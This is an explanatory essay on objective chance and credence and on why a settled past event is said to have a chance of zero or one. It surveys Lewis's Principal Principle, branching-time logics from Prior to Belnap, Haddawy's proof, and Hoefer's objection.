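# Objective and subjective probability of past events: why a settled past has a chance of zero or one

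## What chance, credence and a settled past are

"Probability" can mean either objective chance or credence. An objective chance is a probability determined by the state of the world and its history up to a given time, regardless of what anyone knows. A credence is a person's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, given the evidence that person has. Before a coin is tossed, its chance of landing heads usually matches an observer's credence that it will, but after it lands the two often differ. Many philosophers hold that the chance of a past event is one if the event happened and zero if it did not, a thesis referred to here as the zero-or-one rule. Someone who has not heard the result can still reasonably have a credence of one half that the coin landed heads.

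The philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued in 1945 that science needs two concepts of probability, degree of confirmation and long-run relative frequency. David Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, also used two concepts, but he replaced degree of confirmation with credence and relative frequency with chance. Most of the later debate about past events uses Lewis's terms.

### A coin at three times

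Suppose someone tosses a fair coin at noon, covers it with a hand, and lifts the hand five minutes later. An onlooker knows that the coin is fair but has no other evidence about how it lands.

| Time | Chance of heads | Onlooker's credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After the toss, coin still covered | 1 if it landed heads, 0 if it landed tails | 1/2 |
| After the onlooker sees the coin | 1 if it landed heads, 0 if it landed tails | 1 if it landed heads, 0 if it landed tails |

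The toss changes the chance and leaves the credence where it was. Lifting the hand changes the credence and leaves the chance alone.

In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes flipping a coin, looking at it, covering it and asking for "your" probability of heads. Most people hesitate and then grudgingly repeat "50–50", although there is "no randomness left—just your ignorance". His credence in heads is now one or zero and the other person's is a half, and neither of them is making a mistake. Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin. The chance of heads is then one even before he flips it, while the audience's credence is still a half, so chance and credence can also differ about future events.

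A chance is trivial if it is exactly zero or one. Eagle (2012), in *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?*, states the zero-or-one rule as the claim that, at any time, past outcomes have a trivial chance and only future outcomes can have a non-trivial one. Eagle cites several philosophers who treat this as close to a platitude, and others who reject it.

The covered coin is also an example of a settled matter. A history is one complete possible course of events through all of time. A matter is settled at a time if it is true in every possible history that shares the actual past up to that time, or false in every one. Logicians draw these histories as a tree that branches towards the future. *A logic of time, chance, and action for representing plans* (Haddawy, 1996) gives the example of someone who is unsure whether their company's stock rose or fell yesterday. Objectively, it either certainly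 rose or certainly did not, and nothing they do now will change that. In every history that shares the actual past up to this morning, yesterday's price moved the same way. Ringing a broker would change their credence, and bribing someone to falsify the records would change what people believe from now on, but neither would change how the price moved.

If a matter is settled, its chance is zero or one. But as Haddawy points out, a matter can have a chance of zero or one without being settled. If a real number is picked at random from the interval between 0 and 1, each particular number has probability zero, yet any of them might come up. Lewis would have given each number an infinitesimal chance, smaller than any ordinary fraction but not zero. Coins and share prices don't raise this difficulty because they have only a few possible outcomes.

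### How chance should guide credence

Chance and credence would have little to do with each other without some rule connecting them. Lewis supplied one and named it the Principal Principle, because it seemed to him to capture all we know about chance. In words: a reasonable person who knows the chance of an outcome, and has no evidence about the outcome that bypasses its chance, believes in the outcome to exactly that degree. In symbols:

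C(A | chance of A at t is x, and E) = x

Here A is a proposition, such as "the noon toss lands heads", t is a time, and x is a number from 0 to 1. C is a reasonable initial credence function, which gives the credences a reasonable person would have before getting any evidence, and the vertical bar means "given that". E is any further evidence that is compatible with the chance being x and admissible at t. Suppose t is the moment before noon and x is one half. An onlooker who is sure that the chance of heads is one half, and whose other evidence is all admissible, should then have a credence of one half in heads.

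Admissible evidence bears on an outcome only by bearing on its chance. In one of Lewis's examples, a coin has a displaced centre of mass and has come up heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but a person remains sure that its chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. Her credence in heads should stay at 50%, because the record of earlier tosses is relevant only as a sign that the coin may be biased, and she has already made up her mind about that. Lewis granted that it may be unreasonable to stay so sure given such a record, but he thought this did not matter, since one can still ask what a person who is stubborn about the chance ought to believe about the outcome.

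Now suppose it is afternoon, and a fairly reliable witness has told her that the coin fell heads. She is as sure as before that the chance just before noon was 50%, but her credence in heads should now be close to 100%. The witness's report is inadmissible relative to that time because it bears on the result directly, rather than through the chance before noon.

Lewis did not define admissibility, but he named kinds of evidence that he thought were admissible. The main kind is historical evidence. As a rule, any fact about what has happened up to a time is admissible at that time, so what is admissible changes over time. How the coin falls is inadmissible just before noon and admissible at one o'clock, and Lewis derived the zero-or-one rule from this.

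The onlooker with the covered coin does not break the Principal Principle by believing in heads to degree one half, even though the chance of heads is now one or zero. In the principle, x stands for a particular number, and the principle constrains what she should believe on the supposition that the chance is that number. One may not replace x with the phrase "whatever the chance in fact is". Lewis warned against this substitution because it would oblige people to match chances that they have no means of knowing. The onlooker, for example, would have to be certain of the right answer without looking. The principle requires only that she fully believe in heads given that the chance is now one, and not at all given that it is now zero, and she does not know which is the case.

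### What the zero-or-one rule does not mean

Accepting that a past event has a chance of one or zero tells us very little about the event, because this follows from its date alone. It does not tell us which number is right, and perhaps nobody will ever know. For example, under the rule, the chance that a particular atom in a rock decayed on a particular afternoon ten thousand years ago is now one or zero, even if no trace of the answer remains. It is easy to confuse a chance of one or zero with certainty about what happened, because in ordinary talk "the probability is one" often just means "I am sure".

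A chance of one today does not mean that the event had to happen, or even that it was likely. Lewis imagined a person who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and chooses each turn by tossing a coin. At the entrance, the chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42%. Bad turns cut it to 26% by 11:30, and better ones raise it to 78% by 11:45. The walker reaches the centre at 11:49, and from then on the chance of reaching it by noon is 100%. The earlier chances were still correct at their times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* makes the general point that an event can have a chance of one now without always having had it.

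People say long afterwards that the walker's chance "was" 42%, and the zero-or-one rule does not make them wrong. According to Lewis, speakers who leave out the time usually mean the chance at the start of the period in question, which he called the endpoint chance. Eagle compares "the chance" with "the prime minister", since both phrases can refer to different things at different dates without contradiction. Much of the apparent paradox in the rule disappears once every chance is given a date.

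Chance, in the sense used here, applies to single events. The rule would be absurd if "chance" meant a long-run frequency, because about half of all tosses of fair coins land heads, and that proportion stays about a half when one more coin lands. Lewis argued that chance and frequency are different. If many tosses each have the same chance of heads, somewhere between zero and one, then there is some chance of getting any proportion of heads, including proportions far from the chance on each toss, so the chance and the proportion cannot be the same thing. Loewer, in *David Lewis’ Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, adds that physical theories can assign chances that are irrational numbers, and dividing one count of actual cases by another never gives an irrational number.

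If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, its frequency of heads is also one or zero, but that is because there was only one toss, not because of the zero-or-one rule. The coin's chance of heads before the toss was still a half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* locates that chance in the process, meaning the coin, the way of tossing it and the surrounding conditions. A person who lays the coin on the table heads up gets the same result, but not by chance. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, did not accept chances for single events and restricted probability to events that repeat or come in large numbers. Even on the view that chance and frequency are distinct, frequencies are good evidence of what the chances are.

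### Determinism

A world is deterministic if its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. This is roughly the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*. A world is indeterministic if the same state and laws leave more than one future open.

The difference matters to the first row of the table. Loewer argues that deterministic laws are incompatible with fundamental chances other than zero or one, because no law can make it certain that one state will follow another while the chance of the second state is less than one. If that is right and determinism is true, the coin's chance of heads was already one or zero before the toss. The zero-or-one rule would still hold of the past, but it would no longer distinguish the past from the future, because the future would be settled too. Some philosophers reply that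 a kind of chance is compatible with deterministic laws.

The best evidence for non-trivial chances comes from physics. In orthodox quantum mechanics, if a particle has a definite spin along one axis, measuring its spin along a perpendicular axis has two possible results, each with a probability of 0.5. On the usual understanding, no hidden fact about the particle determines which result occurs. Loewer's example is the GRW theory, a version of quantum mechanics named after Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber. In this theory, the wave function, which describes the physical state of a system, mostly evolves by a deterministic equation, but at any moment there is a chance that it will collapse into a narrower one. Other versions of quantum mechanics, such as the many-worlds interpretation, have no basic chances.

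It is less certain whether an ordinary coin toss is chancy in this sense. Lewis thought it was, arguing that air resistance depends partly on chance events in the chemical bonds between the coin and the air. He doubted that anyone could be sure the chance was exactly 50%, and suggested that readers who shared this doubt think of radioactive decay instead.

### Probability without objective chance

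Some philosophers and statisticians recognise only credence. The best known is Bruno de Finetti, an Italian actuary and mathematician, who wrote in the 1974 preface to his *Theory of Probability* that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". Eric-Jan Wagenmakers reproduces the passage with comments in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*. De Finetti classed belief in objective probability with belief in phlogiston, fairies and witches. Costa (2026) argues in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”* that de Finetti denied that probabilities are properties of the world but kept them as coherent degrees of belief. He measured a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event occurs and nothing if it does not. According to Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of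 probability*, de Finetti also refused to regard such probabilities as guesses at a true objective value.

Someone with this view would drop the middle column of the table. De Finetti held that it makes no difference whether a person is uncertain about an unforeseeable future or an unnoticed past, or whether other people know the answer. He applied this to mathematics too. A person who has not worked out the 2001st to 3000th digits of π can have probabilities about them, although each digit is fixed and anyone with enough patience could compute it. Harold Jeffreys, another founder of modern Bayesian statistics, disagreed. He wrote that, on the data of pure mathematics, it was either certain or impossible that the 10,000th digit of e was a 5, so the probability was not 0.1 even though nobody knew the digit.

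Berkovitz explains that de Finetti represented an event by a quantity that can be written as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Read this way, the zero-or-one rule describes whether an event occurs, not its probability. The rule is then true of tomorrow's toss as well as yesterday's, so it no longer distinguishes the past from the future.

A subjectivist can recover something closer to the original rule by imagining a person with complete information about the past. If she updated her credences on the whole history of the world up to now, she would give credence one to every past event that happened and zero to every one that did not, because that history includes which events happened. Lewis, following a construction of Richard Jeffrey's, described chance itself in a similar way, as reasonable credence given the complete history up to a time and the truth about how chances depend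 on history. De Finetti would have rejected the second condition as one more belief in objective probability, but the history alone is enough to fix the credences for past events.

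## How to read the chance of a past event off a branching tree

To work out the chance of a statement at a time t from a branching tree, take four steps.

1. List the histories.
2. Put histories that agree about everything up to t into the same group.
3. Give each group its own probability distribution, so that the chances within a group add up to one.
4. Find the group that contains the actual history, and add up the chances of the histories in that group in which the statement is true.

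Suppose someone tosses a fair coin at noon and again at one o'clock, and the possible histories differ only in how the coin lands. Call the four histories HH, HT, TH and TT, with the noon toss first. Before noon, all four share the same past, so they form one group and each has a chance of 1/4. Between the tosses, HH and HT form one group because the noon toss landed heads in both, and TH and TT form another because it landed tails. Each history then has a chance of 1/2 within its group. After both tosses, no two histories share a past, so each forms its own group and has a chance of one within it.

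| Statement | Chance before noon | Chance between the tosses | Chance after both tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first toss lands heads | 1/2 | 1 in HH and HT, 0 in TH and TT | 1 in HH and HT, 0 in TH and TT |
| The second toss lands heads | 1/2 | 1/2 in every history | 1 in HH and TH, 0 in HT and TT |
| Both tosses land heads | 1/4 | 1/2 in HH and HT, 0 in TH and TT | 1 in HH, 0 in the others |

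The statement in the top row is true in HH and HT. Before noon, each of these histories has a chance of 1/4, so the statement has a chance of 1/2. Between the tosses, if the actual history is HT, its group is HH and HT, each with a chance of 1/2. The statement is true in both, so its chance is one. If the actual history is TH, the statement is true in neither history of its group, so its chance is zero. The one o'clock toss splits the groups again but doesn't change the chances in this row, because the histories in each group already had the same noon result.

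The chances between the tosses are the chances before noon, conditioned on the result of the noon toss. If the coin lands heads at noon, TH and TT drop out, and dividing the chances of HH and HT by their sum of 1/2 gives each a chance of 1/2. A chance is therefore always the average of the chances that may replace it. "Both tosses land heads" will have a chance of 1/2 if the noon toss lands heads and zero if it lands tails, and the average of these is the 1/4 in the table. Haddawy proves the general rule for his logic. In his example, someone will choose at random between a fair coin and a coin with a 70% chance of heads, and then toss it. Before the choice, the chance of heads is 60%, the average of 50% and 70%.

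The calculation does not depend on what anyone knows, because step four uses the group that contains the actual history even if no one can tell which group that is. An onlooker who missed the noon toss can list both groups but does not know which one she is in, so her credence stays at a half.

### From tense logic to chance

Logicians drew such trees before anyone used them for chance. Saul Kripke described one in a September 1958 letter to Arthur Prior, the founder of tense logic, and Prior developed the idea through the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025), Prior felt that philosophers paid too little attention to how possibilities change over time. He wrote that when they are told something could have happened, they should ask when it could have happened.

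Prior's trees consist of moments. A moment is everything that happens in the whole world at one instant, and a history is a complete path through moments. The trees branch only towards the future, so if two moments both come before a third, one of them comes before the other. This condition would be wrong if the trees represented what people know, since for all anyone knows the present may have come about in several ways. It would also be wrong if the trees consisted of kinds of situation, because different pasts can lead to situations that are exactly alike.

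Suppose someone pockets the coin after the noon toss and every trace of the result disappears. The world after heads may then be just like the world after tails. The two branches on Prior's tree still never join, because a moment is a particular event with its own past. Step two therefore groups histories by their whole past. Grouping them by their present condition would put the heads and tails histories back together, and the chance of heads at noon would go back to 1/2.

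At a moment before noon, "the coin will land heads" is true on some histories and false on others, so the moment alone does not determine whether the sentence is true. In 1970 Richmond Thomason proposed evaluating a sentence at a moment and a history together. A future-tense sentence is true if the event it describes happens later on that history, and a past-tense sentence is true if the event happened earlier on it. "It is settled that the coin landed heads" is true only if the coin landed heads on every history that passes through the moment. Thomason (2007), in *Truth After the Fact in Indeterminist Tense Logic*, restates this theory and calls being settled "historical necessity".

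Chance fits easily into Thomason's scheme. One calculates it by summing over all the histories through a moment, so one needs to specify the moment but not a particular history. Philosophers disagree about whether a prediction can be true before the event, but the sum is the same either way.

In *A Temporal Framework for Conditionals and Chance* (1980), Bas van Fraassen added chances to the branching tree. He required that past events have a chance of zero or one, and that the history of the world up to a time t fix every chance at t. The collection *IFS* later printed his paper together with Lewis's guide to objective chance.

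### Haddawy's constraints

Haddawy based his treatment of chance on van Fraassen's model. He wanted a logic in which designers of planning programs could state their programs' assumptions exactly and prove the programs correct. He derived van Fraassen's two constraints from other constraints instead of stipulating them.

He starts from whole histories. The relation R(t, w, w′) holds when the histories w and w′ are indistinguishable up to and including t. Let G(t, w) be the group of all histories that stand in this relation to w at t. Let ch(t, w; X) be the chance, at t in w, that the actual history is one of those in the set X. Five of his constraints matter for past events:

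- C1: If two histories are indistinguishable up to some time, they are indistinguishable up to every earlier time. This excludes branching into the past.
- C2: At any one time, R divides the histories into groups that do not overlap, and each history belongs to its own group.
- C5: Histories in the same group at t agree on every fact that held, and every event that occurred, over a period ending at or before t.
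- C6: Let w and w′ share a past up to t, and let t′ be t or some later time. If ch(t, w; G(t′, w′)) is above zero, then ch(t′, w′; X) = ch(t, w; X | G(t′, w′)). In words, later chances are earlier chances conditional on what has happened since.
- C7: ch(t, w; G(t, w)) is above zero. In words, the histories that share the actual past have some chance between them.

The chance of a statement at t in w is then the chance of the histories in G(t, w) in which the statement is true.

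### The proof, line by line

Write G for G(t, w), and let A be a statement that some fact held over a period ending at or before t.

1. ch(t, w; G) > 0, by C7.
2. ch(t, w; G) = ch(t, w; G | G), by C6, taking t′ to be t, w′ to be w and X to be G.
3. ch(t, w; G | G) = 1, because the probability of anything given itself is one whenever it is defined. So ch(t, w; G) = 1.
4. A is true in every history in G or in none of them, by C5.
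5. The chance of A is therefore the chance of G, which is one, or the chance of the empty set, which is zero.

Haddawy's own proof consists of the first three lines. He gets the rest from two axioms: present and past facts are inevitably true or inevitably false, and whatever is inevitable has a chance of one.

Strictly speaking, the result is line 3, that all the chance lies with the histories that share the actual past. Haddawy assumed everything else. C5 specifies when histories share a past, and line 4 only applies it. C7 rules out a chance of zero for G, and C6, when t′ = t, rules out every value strictly between zero and one.

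The proof depends on C6. Suppose someone thinks that between the tosses the chance of heads at noon is still 1/2, so she leaves all four histories at 1/4. If the actual history is HH, then G contains HH and HT and has a chance of 1/2. This is compatible with C7 but not with C6, because the chance of G given G is one. She can accept the proof as valid and still reject C6 for the case where t′ is t, because the proof includes no argument for C6.

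Haddawy listed the zero-or-one rule among the properties he wanted chance to have, and then chose constraints that would yield it, so the model is not an argument that the rule is correct. The two-toss tree satisfies all five constraints, which shows that they are consistent, and the model shows what someone who accepts the rule is committed to.

### Where the other chances come from

Haddawy also derives van Fraassen's requirement that history determine the chances. If w and w′ share a past up to t, they belong to the same group. By C6, the chances in w′ equal the chances in w conditional on that group. The group already has chance one, so conditioning on it changes nothing, and the two histories have the same chances at t.

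Van Fraassen questioned this requirement in *Laws and Symmetry*, nine years after proposing it. He asked whether it is really impossible for two worlds to agree on their first two minutes, or two nanoseconds, and still differ in the chances of what comes next. Lewis's view allows such worlds. Christopher Meacham explains in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* that, on accounts like Lewis's, a chance distribution depends on a set of chance laws as well as on a history up to a time. Haddawy's theorem is compatible with this if the same chance laws hold throughout the tree.

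The dispute makes no difference for past events, because histories that share a past contain the same past events, whatever the laws are. The probability distribution within the group does not matter either. If the coin had a 70% chance of heads on each toss, the chance of "the first toss lands heads" would start at 0.7 instead of 0.5, but between the tosses it would still be one or zero, because every probability distribution assigns one to the whole group and zero to the empty set.

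The shape of the tree does not determine the chances of future events, as it does for past ones. A radium atom has a 50% chance of decaying within about 1,600 years. That figure has to come from physics, or from some other account of what chance is, because van Fraassen shows that it cannot be explained by saying that the atom decays in half of its possible futures. If there are finitely many possible futures, one could count them all as equally likely, but he sees no clear reason to. If there are infinitely many and they can be put in a numbered list, they cannot be equally likely, because any positive number added to itself often enough exceeds one. If they form a continuum, each future has a probability of zero, and many distributions meet that condition but give different probabilities of decay within 1,600 years.

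Physics usually supplies chances for single steps, such as one decay or one toss. Müller, in *Probabilities in Branching Structures*, shows how to combine them. He gives each choice point, a moment at which histories divide, a probability distribution over its immediate outcomes. With two dice, one would combine the chances by pairing every outcome of one die with every outcome of the other. This method fails in Müller's example, where someone either stays at home or goes to the races and bets on a horse. Pairing the outcomes gives four combinations, including "stay at home and win the bet", which cannot happen. The alternatives that need a probability are the largest sets of outcomes that can occur together: staying at home, going and winning, and going and losing.

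One then multiplies the chances along each branch. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the person goes and, if so, a 20% chance that the horse wins. Then there is a 40% chance that the person stays at home, a 12% chance that the person goes and the horse wins, and a 48% chance that the person goes and the horse loses. Müller argues that multiplying is the only rule that makes sense for successive events. If the chance of getting from one moment to a later one is a, and from there to a still later one is b, then any model in which the chance of getting from the first to the last is not a times b is faulty.

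Müller starts from the view that probabilities are graded possibilities, which explains why the zero-or-one rule holds. Once the person is at the races, the open possibilities are winning and losing. Staying at home is no longer possible, so it gets no share of the probability, and we no longer multiply by the 60%. Anyone who thinks past events keep their old chances would have to deny that chance is a grade of present possibility.

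### Settled and having a chance of one

A statement can have a chance of one without being settled, as in Haddawy's example above of a random real number between 0 and 1. Before a machine picks the number, "the number will not be exactly 0.5" has a chance of one, but the number is 0.5 in some of the histories that share the past up to that moment.

Now suppose the machine does pick 0.5. A statement that had a chance of one a minute ago is now false, and its chance is zero. In Haddawy's logic, whatever is settled stays settled, but a chance of one can be lost. The most he can prove about its persistence is that a statement with a chance of one has a chance of one of keeping it.

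C6 applies only to groups of histories that had a positive chance beforehand. The histories in which the machine picks 0.5 together had a chance of zero, so one cannot get the new chances by conditioning the old ones on that group. It therefore helps that Haddawy gives every history its own distribution at every time, instead of one distribution at the start. C7 requires the distribution after the draw to give the histories with 0.5 a positive chance. The usual proof then shows that "the number was 0.5" has a chance of one.

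Some future events also have a chance of zero or one, so having such a chance can't be what defines a past event. For example, before the draw, "the number will not be 0.5" already has a chance of one.

Wenmackers (2024), in *Remote Possibilities in Branching Time Structures*, removes the mismatch by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, as Lewis does. Her example is a fair coin tossed forever. In standard probability theory, each complete sequence of results has a probability of zero, so even an ideal observer who learned the whole sequence could not become certain of it by conditioning, which would require dividing by zero. Wenmackers gives every sequence the same infinitesimal probability and assigns zero only to the impossible. She defines the chance of a statement at a moment as the probability that it is true, given all the histories through that moment. On this definition, a statement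 has a chance of exactly one if and only if it is settled.

Wenmackers then distinguishes two grades of possibility. An appreciable possibility has a chance that is not infinitesimal, and a remote possibility has a chance that is infinitesimal but above zero. Before any toss has landed tails, "the coin lands heads every time" is a remote possibility. After the first tails, its chance is exactly zero. Allowing infinitesimal chances therefore doesn't make a sequence that has already failed possible. Her definition also yields the zero-or-one rule without a counterpart of C7, because any group containing at least one history has a positive probability.

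Wenmackers applies the same method to what might have been. Suppose the first four tosses land heads, heads, tails and heads, and someone says, "If the third toss had been heads, the coin could have landed heads every time." Wenmackers goes back up the tree to the moment after the second toss and supposes that the third lands heads. The probability of heads every time is then 8 divided by the infinite number of histories, so it is a remote possibility. We can therefore ask about the chances of events that never happened, even though the actual third toss now has a chance of one or zero.

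The construction with infinitesimals does not single out a unique probability function, and Timothy Williamson has argued against infinitesimal chances for endless tosses altogether. He argues that heads on every toss from the first onwards should be half as probable as heads on every toss from the second onwards, since the first toss is fair. But the two sequences are exactly alike, so he concludes that they should also be equally probable, which is possible only if both probabilities are zero. Wenmackers accepts the first claim but denies that the sequences are equally probable. She allows that the probability of an endless run depends on where the model places the present.

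A reader who would rather not adopt this can keep ordinary probabilities and check separately whether the statement is true in at least one history in the group. Wenmackers points out that this gives the same classification for every set of histories that has an ordinary probability.

### Past-tense sentences about the future

On Monday a woman buys ticket 417 in a lottery with 1,000 tickets, one of which will win in a fair draw on Wednesday. On Tuesday she says, "Yesterday's ticket was the winning one." The sentence is in the past tense and about a ticket she has already bought, but its truth depends on the draw, which has different results in the histories that share the past up to Tuesday. By step four, its chance on Tuesday is 1/1,000. "Yesterday's ticket was number 417" already has a chance of one on Tuesday. By Wednesday evening the first sentence also has a chance of zero or one.

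We can test such a sentence by ignoring its tense and asking whether it could be true in one history and false in another with the same past up to now. If so, the zero-or-one rule does not apply to it yet.

Anyone who builds a formal model faces the same question when deciding what to count as a fact. Thomason notes that the simplest sentences in his logic depend only on the moment, not on the history, so they are automatically settled, though this simplification can be dropped. In Haddawy's logic, C5 has a similar effect. If someone listed "is the winning ticket" as a fact about ticket 417 that held on Monday, all the histories in Tuesday's group would have to agree about it, and therefore about whether 417 comes up on Wednesday. The result for that ticket would then be settled before the draw. The ancient Greek logician Diodorus Cronus argued in a similar direction, from the necessity of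 the past to the necessity of the future. To avoid settling the result early, the model should split the sentence into "she bought ticket 417 on Monday" and "417 comes up on Wednesday".

Looking back after the draw raises a different problem. If 417 wins, it seems right to say that it was true on Monday that her ticket was going to win. But in Thomason's 1970 theory, "true" means "true on every history through the moment", so this was not true on Monday, since another ticket wins on most histories through Monday. Thomason's 2007 solution is to keep track of the moment from which the speaker looks back. A speaker on Wednesday evening who talks about what was true on Monday should consider only the histories that pass through Wednesday evening, and her ticket wins on all of those.

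This does not change Monday's chance. After the draw, it is settled both that "the ticket will win" was true on Monday and that the ticket then had a 1/1,000 chance of winning. Haddawy proves that the value of a past chance is certain afterwards, and one of his sample sentences describes a person who won a lottery despite having a 0.0001 chance.

### Doing without a universal "now"

Grouping histories by whether they agree "up to t" assumes that t is the same time everywhere. In special relativity there is no such time, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and none is more correct than the others. Defenders of branching time know this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu as saying "We use it, but we don't trust it" about the idea of instants that cut across all histories.

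Belnap (1992), in *Branching Space-Time*, replaced moments with point events, each of which happens at a single place and time. An event's causal past consists of the events that come before it in a causal order, which doesn't depend on a frame of reference. Belnap defined a history as a largest possible set of events in which any two, however distant, have a later event in common. This replaced the definition of a history as a single line of moments, which no longer worked once events took the place of moments. If a measurement of an electron's spin can come out up or down, an event in which it came out up and an event in which it came out down have no later event in common, so they belong to different histories.

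The four steps need only a small change. To find the chance of something from the standpoint of an event e, we group together the histories that contain e. Belnap shows that a history containing an event also contains that event's whole causal past. So if a coin landed heads in the causal past of e, every history in the group contains that outcome, and none contains the coin's landing tails on that toss. The zero-or-one rule then follows as before, with "in the causal past of e" in place of "before t".

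The change matters for distant events. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin so far away that its light takes ten minutes to reach an onlooker, who looks at her watch five minutes after the toss by her own reckoning. The result is not in the causal past of her looking at the watch, and the histories in which she looks at it include some with heads and some with tails. The chance of heads is therefore still 1/2 relative to her, though it is one or zero relative to someone standing over the coin. Both are objective chances, and the difference does not depend on what either person knows. Belnap, Müller and Placek (2021), in *Branching Space-Times*, describe real possibility as varying with place as well as time, so that what is really possible in Cleveland may not be in San Francisco.

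Probabilities in this setting combine in two ways. For events that follow one another causally, one still multiplies along the branch. For causally separate events, such as the throws of two dice at a distance, Müller again pairs every outcome of one with every outcome of the other, and their probabilities may be correlated. Weiner and Belnap suggest in *How causal probabilities might fit into our objectively indeterministic world* that, at least in simple cases, one can compute the probability of any transition from the basic probabilities of its originating causes.

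Belnap's original theory included choice points, the last events that histories share before they divide. *New Foundations for Branching Space-Times*, by Belnap, Müller and Placek, drops them because they make it hard to represent some of the space-times that physics allows. The argument about past events needs only the principle that a history containing an event also contains that event's causal past, so it holds with or without choice points.

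## Whether the zero-or-one rule is justified

Haddawy built his model to yield the zero-or-one rule, so the reasons for accepting the rule have to come from elsewhere. Lewis started from ordinary opinion. In his example of a person walking through a labyrinth, the walker's chance of reaching the centre by noon rises and falls until the walker arrives at 11:49. Lewis thought it obvious that the chance is 100% "then and forevermore".

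The changes before 11:49 are hard to deny. Anyone betting at 11:30 on whether the walker will make it should use the 26% chance at that time, not the 42% chance at the entrance. The final change, to 100% at 11:49, is easier to dispute. Someone could say that entering the labyrinth gives a 42% chance of success, that standing at a certain junction at 11:30 gives a 26% chance, and that both facts always remain true. We stop using either number after 11:49, but perhaps only because we have seen the walker arrive, not because a chance of 100% has replaced them. The labyrinth shows that chances depend on the stage a process has reached, but not that there is a further chance once the process is over.

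### Lewis's derivation

Lewis also derived the rule from the Principal Principle. Let A be a proposition about something that happened before a time t, such as "the noon toss landed heads" when t is one o'clock. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A at t is x.

1. As a rule, any proposition entirely about what has happened up to t is admissible at t. A is such a proposition, so A is admissible.
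2. The Principal Principle holds for any admissible evidence that is compatible with X. If A is compatible with X, we can use A itself as the evidence, which gives C(A | X and A) = x.
3. The probability of A, given A and anything compatible with it, is one. So C(A | X and A) = 1.
4. Therefore x = 1.

So if A is true, its chance at t is one, unless its chance is undefined. If A is false, the same steps show that its negation has a chance of one, so A has a chance of zero.

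Suppose that at one o'clock the chance that the coin landed heads at noon is still 1/2. By step 2, a person who is certain both of that chance and that the coin landed heads should believe in heads only to degree 1/2. That is absurd, so either the chance is not 1/2 or step 2 does not apply.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the Principal Principle but rejects the conclusion has to reject step 1. Lewis qualified step 1 with the words "as a rule", because a past that contained seers or time travellers might include information about later tosses. He then proceeded as if there were no exceptions. The word "entirely" in step 1 excludes sentences like "Yesterday's ticket was the winning one", which are partly about the future.

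### Hoefer's objection

Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, rejects step 1 even for a past with no seers in it. He relies on Lewis's own idea that admissible evidence bears on an outcome only through its chance. If we learn that yesterday's coin landed tails, we can conclude that it didn't land heads without considering the chance of heads. Hoefer concludes that the result of a toss is the clearest possible case of inadmissible evidence about that toss. If so, A can't serve as the evidence in step 2, and the derivation fails.

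Hoefer prefers to say that yesterday's toss was a chance event and that the chance of heads was and still is 1/2. In his view, the difference between past and future is that we have plenty of inadmissible evidence about past chance events and little or none about future ones, so we rarely have a use for the chances of past events. We do use them when we lack such evidence. For example, if Hoefer tosses a fair coin, writes down the result and offers a bet on it the next day, the other person should have a credence of 1/2 in heads and can reasonably bet either way, provided that Hoefer doesn't choose who bets on which side.

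Eagle supplies the reply that Lewis would probably have given: evidence that the coin landed tails is evidence that heads now has a chance of zero, so it does affect credence in heads through the chance. But this reply persuades only people who already think that past events have a chance of zero or one, just as Hoefer's objection persuades only people who already think that past events keep their old chances. Eagle concludes that the dispute about admissibility repeats the dispute about chance, because we have no independent way of telling which evidence is admissible.

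Hoefer also suspects that the rule depends on a picture of time in which the present moves forward and the past becomes fixed behind it. He sees the same picture in the idea that a coin has a tendency to land heads, which is used up once the coin has landed. Eagle replies that the rule doesn't need this picture. Someone who thinks that all times are equally real can still say that a vase is fragile on Monday and in pieces on Tuesday, or that the chance of heads is 1/2 at one time and zero at a later one. According to Eagle, the rule depends on present events being unable to influence past ones, and this doesn't require a moving present.

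### What admissibility and time each contribute

Lewis restated the Principal Principle in a form that does not mention admissibility. Let H be the complete history of the world up to a time, and let T be the complete theory of how chances depend on history. Then

C(A | T and H) = the chance of A, according to T, after history H

The zero-or-one rule follows directly. If A is a true proposition about the past, H includes it, so the left-hand side is one and the chance must be one too.

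In *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*, Meacham (2010) argues that the original version of the principle needed an admissibility clause to make it strong enough. Suppose that A would have a chance of 1/2 under just two combinations of theory and history, and that someone thinks these equally likely. Without the clause, the principle requires only that she have a credence of 1/2 in A given that one combination or the other is actual. She could meet this requirement by being certain of A given one and certain that A is false given the other. That is unreasonable, since the chance is 1/2 either way. The clause rules it out by letting her add evidence about which combination is actual, so that she must have a credence of 1/2 given each.

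This suggests an exact definition, on which evidence is admissible if it only rules out whole combinations of theory and history, never part of one. The result of an earlier toss meets this condition because each history already includes it, but the result of a later toss doesn't, because the same history up to now is compatible with both heads and tails. Past facts are therefore admissible, as Lewis wanted, at least in worlds where time behaves normally.

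But this doesn't refute Hoefer. The definition has this consequence only because Lewis had already made chance depend on the complete history up to a time. If the chance of heads depended only on the coin and how someone tossed it, both heads and tails would be compatible with the facts that fix the chance, so the outcome would be inadmissible even a day later.

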